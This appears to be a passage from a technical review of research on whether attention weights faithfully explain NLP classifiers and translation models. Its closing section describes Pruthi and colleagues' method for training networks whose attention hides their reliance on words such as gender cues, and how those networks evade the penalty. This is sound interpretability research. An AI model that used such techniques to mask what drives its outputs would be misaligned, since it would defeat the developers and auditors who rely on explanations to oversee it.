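Attention came last, behind a method that would give the same ranking for any summary of the article. This result counts against using averaged attention to point readers to supporting sentences. But it is weak evidence about faithfulness, as is a poor match with human word alignments, because the similarity methods do best on CNN/Daily Mail without any access to the model.

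The way the benchmark was built makes the sentences that support a summary match the sentences the model used more closely than they normally would. Suhara and Alikaniotis dropped the summaries that annotators couldn't write from the marked sentences. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed a large part of the XSum material. Annotators judged only 37.3% of PEGASUS's XSum summaries fully reconstructable, against 95.0% on CNN/Daily Mail. The discarded summaries are the ones where the model is most likely to have drawn on something other than supporting sentences, and where a reader would most need a highlight to show this.

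Suhara and Alikaniotis also tested directly whether the summarisers use sentences that people had left unmarked, by giving them only the marked ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, PEGASUS's single-word ROUGE score rose from 47.13 to 47.55 and BART's from 45.56 to 47.53. On XSum, PEGASUS's score fell from 53.40 to 48.36 and BART's from 50.32 to 47.29, and some of the new summaries contained invented details. The unmarked sentences had evidently helped the XSum models, although people saw no need for them. Suhara and Alikaniotis suggest that these sentences provide context that makes the model more confident.

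## Swapping the attention weights: the dispute over attention as explanation

A deletion test changes the source and lets the network compute new attention weights for what is left. An experimenter can test the weights themselves by keeping the source fixed, replacing the weights and seeing whether the output changes. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, did this and concluded that attention heatmaps can mislead people about why a network gave its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiments did not prove this conclusion.

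Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from classifiers, networks that process a text and choose a label, such as "positive" for a film review. Jain and Wallace set aside sequence-to-sequence tasks, which include translation and summarisation, because they believed people care about interpretability more often in classification. Their main network has a bidirectional LSTM encoder, like See and colleagues' summariser, and one set of attention weights. In the two-label case it outputs

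$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta^\top \sum_i a_i h_i\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a trained vector. Everything the output layer receives has passed through the weighted average. If the label survives a change of weights, the encoder states must have been more or less interchangeable for that label. In a summariser there is a second possibility, since the decoder state may have been enough to produce the word.

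### Ranking words by attention and by other measures

According to Jain and Wallace, attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first requirement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by the size of gradient times input, and by leave-one-out, which is the deletion test applied to one word at a time. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

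$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. A value of 0.37 means the two rankings put a random pair of words in the same order just over two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

They also tried a much simpler averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector without using the words around it. The table gives the mean correlation between attention and each measure. Ranges in the table cover the different labels or the three bAbI tasks.

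| Data | Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Film review sentences, positive or negative | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| ADR Tweets | Tweets that mention a bad drug reaction | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
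| AG News | World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | Hospital discharge summaries, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | Hospital discharge summaries, acute or chronic | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | Missing name in a statement about a news article | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI | Questions about tiny stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
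| SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The contrast between the encoders is more informative than the low figures on their own. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradient for the input vector $e_i$ of word $i$ is proportional to

$$\sum_j a_j\, \theta^\top \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial e_i}$$

With the averaging encoder, word $i$ affects only its own state, so the sum has a single term and the attention weight $a_i$ multiplies the whole gradient. This almost guarantees a fairly high correlation between attention and the gradient. With the recurrent encoder, every word can affect every state, so a word with almost no attention can have a large gradient through its neighbours, and a heavily attended word can have a small one. Attention also agreed better with leave-one-out under the averaging encoder,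 by about 0.375 on average, even though leave-one-out does not have the attention weight as a factor in the same way. Both comparisons support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that mixing in the encoder weakens the link between the weight at a position and the word there.

They acknowledged that irrelevant words might lower $\tau$, because a long text has many words whose exact ranking hardly matters. But they pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, typically by 0.2 or more, and noise should have lowered that agreement too. This reply is only partly convincing, because a gradient approximates the effect of deleting a word. Those two measures may therefore agree even on the ranking of words that barely matter, while there is no particular reason to expect attention to agree with them.

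A low correlation counts against attention only if the other measures are good ones. Jain and Wallace were careful not to call them ground truth, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked the premise by comparing five newer attribution methods with one another and with attention. The five were integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a network's internal values with those for a neutral input), LIME (which fits a simple formula to the outputs for masked versions of the text) and two approximations of SHAP. The averages below leave out pairs of methods that share most of their algorithm.

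| Network | Agreement among the five methods | Agreement of attention with them |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT, a small transformer | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In the BiLSTM, attention was the outlier, as Jain and Wallace had found. In the transformer, DistilBERT, attention correlated slightly better with the other methods than they did with one another. Rejecting attention there for its low correlations would mean rejecting at least four of the five alternatives too. The two rows aren't quite comparable, since for DistilBERT the researchers had to combine the weights of several layers into one score per word.

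Kendall's $\tau$ can also be low when a reader would see agreement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows heatmaps from all the methods for one sentence of a film review. Almost all highlight "technically", and the maps look alike at first glance, yet their average correlation is 0.01. Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, while readers look mostly at the darkest words.

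Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Their 2022 paper recommends instead that people check whether an explanation fits their intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. On its own, the human check would measure plausibility. When two methods rank the same words differently, the rankings can't both be right about how much each word affected the output, but finding out which is closer takes an experiment on the network.

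### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace computed the encoder states as usual and then shuffled the attention weights among the positions. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured change by total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two labels, TVD is the size of the change in the probability of either label.

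One film review included the phrase "what a waste of time". The network concentrated its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Randomly shuffling the attention weights among the words typically changed that probability by 0.006. Across the datasets, shuffling left the prediction nearly the same for many texts in which one word had a large weight.

They also searched deliberately for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. In its simplest form, with $a$ for the original weights and $a'$ for the adversarial ones, the search is

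$$\max_{a'} \; \text{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(a'), \hat{y}(a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The full version searches for several alternatives at once and favours ones that differ from one another.

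Such weights can be easy to find, because different weights can give the same weighted average. In an invented example, three states have scores of 4, 0 and 2 for "positive". Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an average score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1, although the two heatmaps highlight entirely different words.

In the film review, the adversarial search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction. For many texts in their data, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the original ones. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was sharply concentrated.

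The Diabetes data were the main exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that left the prediction unchanged. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the discharge summary almost determine the diagnosis. A summariser may well depend on a few words in a similar way when it writes a name or a score that occurs once in the article.

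Some alternative attention weights are less damaging to the case for attention as explanation than their distance from the original weights suggests. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how the original weights highlight "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, while the adversarial weights highlight it in the sentence about John. The output changed by only 0.003, but both heatmaps highlight the word that answers the question. A pointer-generator adds up the weights on all occurrences of a word when it copies, so the two heatmaps would be equivalent for copying.

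### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the weights to zero instead of moving them. They scaled up the remaining weights to sum to 1 again, because otherwise the average would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training. Then they ran only the layers after attention. This test is more lenient than leave-one-out because it checks only whether attention ranks the encoder states correctly, not whether each state still represents its own word.

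They trained 24 classifiers to assign one of five or ten labels to Yahoo questions and to reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The last attention layer weights whole sentences in half of the classifiers and words in the other half.

Attention did reasonably well when they removed one weight at a time. Removing the state with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were almost equal. But the effects were often small, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the sentence-level classifiers with recurrent encoders, removing the top sentence changed the label in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although the texts usually had ten sentences or fewer.

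Serrano and Smith then removed weights, starting with the largest, until the label changed. They repeated this in a random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight. If a ranking is good, the label should change after few removals. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

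An appendix result complicates the comparison for readers who look only at the darkest word in a heatmap. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the state ranked highest by attention changed the label more often than removing the one ranked highest by the gradient. The gradient's advantage must therefore come mostly from identifying sets of states that work together. Gradient times attention gave the better top-ranked state in all 24 models, so the weights evidently contain useful information that a heatmap of the weights alone shows poorly.

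Serrano and Smith often had to remove a surprisingly large share of the attention weights before a model's label changed, particularly in word-level models with recurrent encoders, where the attention usually covered hundreds of words. Labels changed sooner when the encoder mixed each word with only its two neighbours on either side, and much sooner when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the important information over many states.

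If the label stays the same after the top weights are removed, that doesn't prove those weights had no role. When five sentences of a question are about sport, the network can still label it "Sports" after any one of them is removed. Serrano and Smith mention this, and the same redundancy complicates tests that delete source sentences one at a time. They also warn that a change of label is too coarse a measure when the output has many possible values, as in translation. For a summariser, replacing "beat" with "defeated" would count as a change although the meaning stays the same. Measuring the drop in the log-probability of "beat" avoids that problem.

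### Four tests from the other side

Wiegreffe and Pinter make two objections to the adversarial weights, the first being that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". The network computes it from the encoder states, using a part trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They had admitted that their weights might be unlikely under the attention module.

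The second objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention offers an explanation, and finding another doesn't make it false. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that alternatives are very easy to find for a two-label classifier, because it reduces an average IMDB review of 179 tokens to a single number. With 179 weights that must sum to 1, an experimenter can choose 178 freely, and keeping the prediction fixed removes only one of those choices. In CNN question answering, which has the most open-ended output of Jain and Wallace's tasks, it was considerably harder to change the attention weights without changing the prediction.

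They then ran four tests on six of the two-label datasets, with nearly the same BiLSTM. In the first test, they trained a version of the network in which every position gets the same weight. The table compares the F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive texts the network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| Data | Learnt attention | Uniform weights |
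|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. This is a fair criticism of Jain and Wallace's choice of data, since shuffling the weights will do little harm if making them uniform does almost none. It is less reassuring for someone using a highlighting tool, because the AG News classifier would produce a heatmap for every article and nothing in the heatmap would show that the weights were nearly superfluous.

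Neely and colleagues ran the same comparison on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT. Learnt attention did not improve the BiLSTM's accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points on any of five datasets. It improved DistilBERT's by 1.1 points on IMDB and by 18 points on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Some of that gap may exist because DistilBERT was pretrained with ordinary attention, which the comparison then removed. Still, most of the early dispute was about networks that relied on attention far less than a transformer does.

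In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to measure how much attention varies by chance. On SST, the attention stayed similar from one run to the next. For patients without diabetes, it was fairly arbitrary even without an adversary, so very different adversarial weights are unsurprising there. This variation is compatible with faithful attention, because two networks may classify a text equally well while using it differently. But a highlight may depend on the training run, so readers can't treat it as a fact about the text.

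For the third test they trained a complete second network to imitate the predictions of the first while attending elsewhere. With $\hat{y}$ and $a$ for the original network's prediction and attention, and $\hat{y}'$ and $a'$ for the adversary's, the loss for each text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(a' \,\|\, a)$$

The second term rewards attention that differs from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Because one set of trained parameters must work for every text, this adversary has much less freedom than a separate search for each text. The table gives F1 scores, with the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original attention in brackets.

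| Data | Original network | Adversary, smaller $\lambda$ | Adversary, $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.690 (0.65) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.938 (0.58) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.815 (0.62) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.905 (0.62) |

On IMDB, a properly trained network can attend to almost entirely different positions and classify just as well, so the original weights aren't unique there, despite the objection about detached weights. On Diabetes, the more distant adversary did worse than a network with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent suggested by the text-by-text search "a considerable exaggeration". Other researchers have deliberately trained networks to show misleading attention.

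In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the attention weights to guide a simpler network, which processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average of the results. They fixed the weights of that average in advance and trained the rest of the network. The table gives the F1 scores. The adversary's weights come from the networks in the last column of the previous table.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
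|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learnt by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learnt itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are clearly not arbitrary. On three of the four datasets, it performed much worse with the adversary's weights. On the fourth, Anemia, the adversary's weights worked just as well as the BiLSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to a few informative words and partly to the adversary's weights differing less from the BiLSTM's on that dataset.

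They take the results as evidence that ordinary training leads the network to prefer useful words. That seems right, but usefulness to a second network doesn't show that the first network relied on those words. The IMDB adversary scored 0.905, and nothing reached its output except the states it attended to, so its weights accurately reflected how it mixed them. Yet with the same weights, the simple network scored only 0.700, well below the 0.863 it scored with uniform weights. The most likely reason is that the adversary's encoder had moved information from the informative words to other positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a vector at "movie" that might come only 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". The guide test therefore measures, at least in part, how closely each attended state still matches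 its own word.

### What follows from an equivalent alternative

Suppose someone moves the attention from "victorious" to "Saturday" and the summariser still gives "beat" the same probability. The weight on "victorious" was then unnecessary for that result, given the encoder states and the other information available to the summariser. This does not show that the summariser used "Saturday" in the original run. In that run it computed its average of the encoder states with the original weights, which the highlight shows correctly.

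Jain and Wallace's claim that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible is too quick. If two source sentences both report Germany's win, either may be sufficient for the network to write "beat", and then neither is necessary. Jain and Wallace allow for this when they write that attention might give sufficient reasons without giving all of them. But people usually take a highlight to mean that the network would have written something else without the highlighted word. If different attention weights produce the same output, the original weight doesn't justify that stronger conclusion.

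Moving attention off "waste" leaves the word in the review, and the states at neighbouring positions still contain information about it. The prediction could therefore depend entirely on the word and hardly at all on the weight at its position. The highlight would then be right about the word by luck, and only deleting "waste" from the input could reveal the dependence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the network would never produce the swapped weights resembles Madsen and colleagues' condition that a valid test should use inputs the network's training supports. The objection is serious when a swap changes the prediction, because the later layers may just be reacting to an unfamiliar mixture. It matters less when the prediction stays the same, as Jain and Wallace mostly found. The trained adversary avoids unfamiliar mixtures, but it is a different network with its own encoder. It can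 therefore show that the task doesn't force one pattern of attention, but not whether the first network's prediction depended on its weights.

A more radical objection rules attention out as an explanation by definition. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that a causal explanation requires changing one variable while keeping the others fixed, and that nobody can do this with attention in a deep network. This seems too strong for a classifier with a single attention layer, since Jain and Wallace changed the weights while keeping the encoder states fixed. It is more persuasive for a transformer, where changing the weights in one layer changes the inputs to all the layers above.

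Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "explanation". For Jain and Wallace, an explanation identifies which inputs are responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers use the word for any plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. There can be several such accounts of the same decision, and researchers need studies with people to judge how good they are. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternative weights that give the same prediction are not a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agree with Jain and Wallace when the word is used in the stricter sense. They write that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not reveal how it gets from inputs to outputs.

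In their 2020 article, Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference between faithful and plausible explanations with a system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. They consider this explanation faithful if the system really works that way, however implausible it sounds, and say the system's designer would need to know.

In slides for a talk on their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation: the network needs it to perform well, other trained networks can't easily replace it, and its weights are useful outside their original context. The Diabetes dataset comes closest to meeting them, although an adversary could still change the weights a fair amount without hurting performance. SST does badly on the first two. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on the task and the data. But even if a network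 met all three conditions, a reader couldn't be sure that any one highlight was faithful, since the conditions describe averages over a dataset.

### Attribution methods instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova ask who wants the explanation and what for. They find that most of these papers aim to learn which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer, who needs an answer that is faithful to the model even if it seems implausible. They argue that there is no good reason to use attention for this purpose, because other methods were designed for it. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion usually take account of the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention describes one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from the words.

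They also find it ironic that correlation studies judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, when researchers could use the gradients in the first place. They don't accept convenience as a defence of attention, because a gradient takes only one line of code in a common software library and one backward pass through the network, which is still very fast.

The best defence of attention begins with the weaknesses of its rivals. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular alternative, and they admit that some are unreliable, that occlusion gives the network unfamiliar inputs, and that a list of word scores can hardly explain a deep network. A developer who follows their advice still has to choose a method, and the choice can change the explanation. In DistilBERT experiments by Neely and colleagues, two approximations of SHAP correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18, although both are meant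 to estimate the same quantity.

But attention isn't right just because the alternatives disagree, and deletion gives a way to choose between the methods. In Xu and Durrett's tests on BART, integrated gradients beat attention, which supports Bastings and Filippova. But attention beat occlusion on single tokens, so a developer can't assume that every method designed for attribution will beat attention.

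Attention is easier to defend when the goal is something other than explaining a model's output. Bastings and Filippova consider the role of attention inside a network a good research question. They also cite a study in which people completed a task faster with attention that had been supervised in training than with random or unsupervised attention. The legal editors who corrected case summaries at Thomson Reuters were more like those users than like model developers. A highlight that helps an editor find the right paragraph is useful even if it explains the summary poorly, provided the editor doesn't assume that the network assessed the pale text and rated it unimportant.

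Another defence of attention is that its critics tested it on tasks where it matters least. Vashishth and colleagues, whom Bastings and Filippova cite, found that uniform weights make a translation system substantially worse, while random weights barely affect text classification. Bastings and Filippova reply that attribution methods also gave better word alignments than attention in translation, though a good alignment is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In 2023 Chaszczewicz described the dispute as ongoing.

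The classifier results could overstate or understate how easily a summariser's attention weights can be swapped without changing its output. A swap that keeps "beat" as the output has to preserve its probability among 50,000 vocabulary words, including close alternatives such as "defeat" and "win", which is harder than preserving a classifier's single number. But if the decoder state already makes "beat" nearly certain, almost any weights will produce it.

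## Swapping the attention weights in models that write text

A summariser chooses from thousands of words at every step, and many of those choices depend on the source. Swapping its attention weights could therefore harm its output more than it would harm a classifier's, unless the decoder state already determines the next word.

Most of the experiments that could settle this use translation systems. These have the same encoder, attention and decoder structure as See and colleagues' plain attention model, but they are an imperfect substitute for summarisers. A translation system has to account for nearly every source word, whereas a summariser leaves most of them out and often has several acceptable next words.

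### Replacing the weights at every step

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared text classifiers with English–German translation systems. They made all the attention weights equal, drew them at random, or shuffled the learnt ones. They tested equal weights both in networks trained with them throughout and in normally trained networks at test time only. The scores below are accuracy for the classifiers and BLEU for the translation systems. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

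| Data | Learnt weights | Equal in training and testing | Equal in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, classification | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB, classification | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp, classification | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary, translation | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

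Shuffling the attention weights lowers the BLEU score of the model that translates image captions (Multi30k) to 1.6, so almost nothing of the translation is left. Vashishth and colleagues report that making all the weights equal in both training and testing causes an average relative loss of 51.2% in translation and 0.1% in classification. The figures in their table give a loss of about 0.6% for classification, but this hardly affects the comparison.

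The two columns for equal weights measure different things. A caption translator that never had learnt attention still scores 20.9, so the task can be done moderately well without it. A translator that did learn attention scores 1.9 when equal weights replace its own, so this network depended heavily on its learnt weights. The same gap appears on IMDB but is smaller. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform weights is the kind in the first column, and it can make a network look less dependent on its attention than it is.

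Vashishth and colleagues also report large losses on tasks with two input texts, but these are less informative. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, equal weights lower accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. In the model as they describe it, the output layer receives only a weighted average of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects only the weights. When the weights are equal, the output therefore does not depend on the second sentence.

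They explain the contrast with single-text classification by arguing that a classifier's weights depend only on the text and are really a gate, so they can't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. I don't think that follows.

A gate also controls how much of each state reaches the output. The loss of 6.3 points on IMDB means that the weights mattered for some reviews.

Vashishth and colleagues also had annotators judge whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. The annotators judged them relevant in 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI stories. With shuffled weights, the network still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, but it answered only 24% of the bAbI questions correctly. The highlighted words therefore looked relevant whether or not the network depended heavily on its weights.

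### Replacing the weights for one word

When every step gets the wrong weights, one bad word leads to another, so a BLEU score near zero can't show which output words needed attention. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, changed the weights for one output word at a time and left the rest of the translation unchanged. Their German–English system had an LSTM encoder and decoder and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

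In one example, the system translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". When Moradi and colleagues took all the attention off that word and gave "alle" ("everyone") the largest weight, the system still wrote "accessible".

They counted how often the output word stayed the same after such changes, separating function words such as "the" and "is" from content words. The first three rows are their counterfactual attention, and they used the last four to learn what the decoder needs.

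| Change to the weights | Function words that survive | Content words that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, so that another word has the largest | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Last encoder state only | 20% | 2% |
| Most-attended state only | 71% | 83% |
| Largest kept, the others made equal | 86% | 86% |

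Function words make up 68% of the output, so about 53% of all words stay the same under at least one of the three counterfactual changes. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights can't reliably justify the system's choices. They call their percentages lower bounds because a longer search would find more alternatives. However, equal weights don't highlight a different source word, so an output word that stays the same under that change is weaker evidence against the original highlight than the "alle" example.

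Attention does fairly well on content words. Removing the most-attended state changes 85% of them, and keeping only that state preserves 83%, so for at least 68% of content words the state was both necessary and sufficient, given the decoder state. Xu and Durrett's examples "minister" and "Khan" each had only one of these properties. However, the result applies to encoder states rather than individual source words, because each state also contains information from neighbouring words.

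Tuckey and colleagues argued that attention only slightly adjusts what the decoder already has, but their relevance maps involved no change to a running model, such as setting all the attention weights to zero. When this translator's weights were set to zero, no content word survived, and the comma was the only function word that did. Some of the collapse may be a reaction to strange input, since a context vector of zeros never occurred in training, but the result is hard to reconcile with attention as a slight adjustment. Tuckey and colleagues' summariser performed poorly and may simply have used attention less.

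The content words that most often stay the same when the weights are swapped include "bit" (88%), "course" (87%), "thank" (83%) and "states" (73%). Most of these probably complete a phrase, as in "of course" or "United States", much as "Khan" follows "Sadiq". The marker that ends the translation stays the same in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that particular hidden units track length, and advise against using attention to explain why a translation stops too early. The same advice seems sensible for a summary that leaves out the end of a story.

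### Numbers, nouns and particles

*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a second paper by the same three researchers, turns the test into a score, the share of output words that change under all three counterfactual methods. A high score means that the words depend on the weights. For German–English translation, the score was 76% for content words and 32% for function words. The paper also reports scores by part of speech.

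| Part of speech | German–English | Czech–English |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 84% | 79% |
| Adjectives | 68% | 69% |
| Nouns | 63% | 64% |
| Verbs | 47% | 50% |
| Determiners | 35% | 38% |
| Punctuation | 19% | 28% |
| Particles | 13% | 17% |

Only numbers exceed the 76% figure for content words as a whole. This is odd, so the order is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. By this ranking, a highlight under a score like "2-0" would deserve more trust than one under a verb like "beat", and a highlight under a full stop would deserve hardly any.

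Moradi and colleagues then trained the network to depend on its weights. They added a term to the loss,

$$\log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \text{altered weights})$$

which is low when the original word $\hat{y}$ becomes improbable under altered weights. In German–English, the score rose from 76% to 89% for content words and from 32% to 86% for function words, and BLEU improved slightly, from 24.85 to 25.21. Since training used the same three changes as the test, some improvement was to be expected. But training with shuffled weights alone also raised the Czech–English score for function words under equal weights from 48% to 97%, so the network had learnt more than a response to one trick. It had learnt to depend on the weighted states, which is still not the same as depending on the words printed at those positions.

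In their comparison, a penalty on spread-out attention weights halved the weights' average entropy in German–English, from 0.89 to 0.43, but left the scores practically unchanged at 76% and 33%. The sharpening did not make the output depend more on the weights, even though a display with one very dark word may look more decisive than one with many pale words.

Moradi and colleagues expect larger models to do worse on this test, because a decoder that is better at predicting the next word relies less on attention. They did not check this. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) view attention weights in transformers more favourably, concluding in their paper's title that the weights fail at word alignment but "Largely Explain Model Predictions". Researchers were still studying how to evaluate explanations of translation models in 2026 (*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine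 Translation*, 2026).

### Training attention to look elsewhere

The swaps so far impose weights on a network that would not have produced them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to produce misleading weights themselves. They chose a set of words that the network should appear to ignore and added a penalty to the training loss:

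$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} a_i\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words. The penalty grows with the attention on those words, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The network can still use the words in some other way.

One BiLSTM classified short biographies as describing surgeons or physicians, in data where gender was a strong clue. With the weaker penalty, attention on words such as "Ms." fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Accuracy was 93.3% without the gender words, so the network evidently still used them. Three graduate students looked at the highlights and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's.

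For models that write text, Pruthi and colleagues used three artificial tasks and English–German translation. In the artificial tasks, the network had to copy a sequence, reverse it, or swap each pair of neighbours, so the researchers knew which input word each output word required. They forbade attention to that word. For translation, they forbade attention to the word that the program fast-align matched to the output word. The table leaves out the swapping task, where accuracy never fell below 99.8% under either penalty. "Share" is the proportion of attention on forbidden words.

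| Attention | Copying: accuracy (share) | Reversing: accuracy (share) | Translation: BLEU (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt normally | 99.9 (98.8%) | 100 (94.1%) | 24.4 (20.6%) |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100 (27.3%) | 100 (27.6%) | 23.7 (7.0%) |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 92.9 (0.02%) | 99.8 (0.01%) | 20.6 (1.1%) |
| Equal weights | 93.8 (5.2%) | 88.1 (4.7%) | 18.5 (5.9%) |
| No attention | 84.1 (0%) | 84.1 (0%) | 14.9 (0%) |

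A network can reverse a sequence almost perfectly even when none of the words it needs are highlighted. Pruthi and colleagues write that the manipulated models outperform models with equal attention weights or no attention, which is true except for copying under the stronger penalty.

Making the attention weights misleading lowers performance more in translation than in the biographies. The weaker penalty still leaves the matching words with more attention than equal weights would give them, and the stronger one lowers the BLEU score by 3.8 points, about 16%. The normal translator also put only 20.6% of its attention on the matching words, so there was less attention to move away from them.

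The networks got around the penalty in several ways. Some recurrent networks moved the information to neighbouring states, so their attention maps are off by one or two positions. Others put all their attention on the first state. The method varied with the network's random starting values. A classifier with no encoder to mix the words instead lengthened the vectors of the forbidden words, which made up for their tiny weights. Koehn and Knowles had found attention that was off by one position in a translation model that was not trained to deceive, so at least the first method can also arise by accident.

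### Moving weight off a copied word

Pruthi and colleagues' copying network had no pointer and generated each word from its vocabulary, so it could get information about the word from any position. Copying can't be obscured this way in a pointer-generator, because the attention on a source word is part of the probability of outputting that word.

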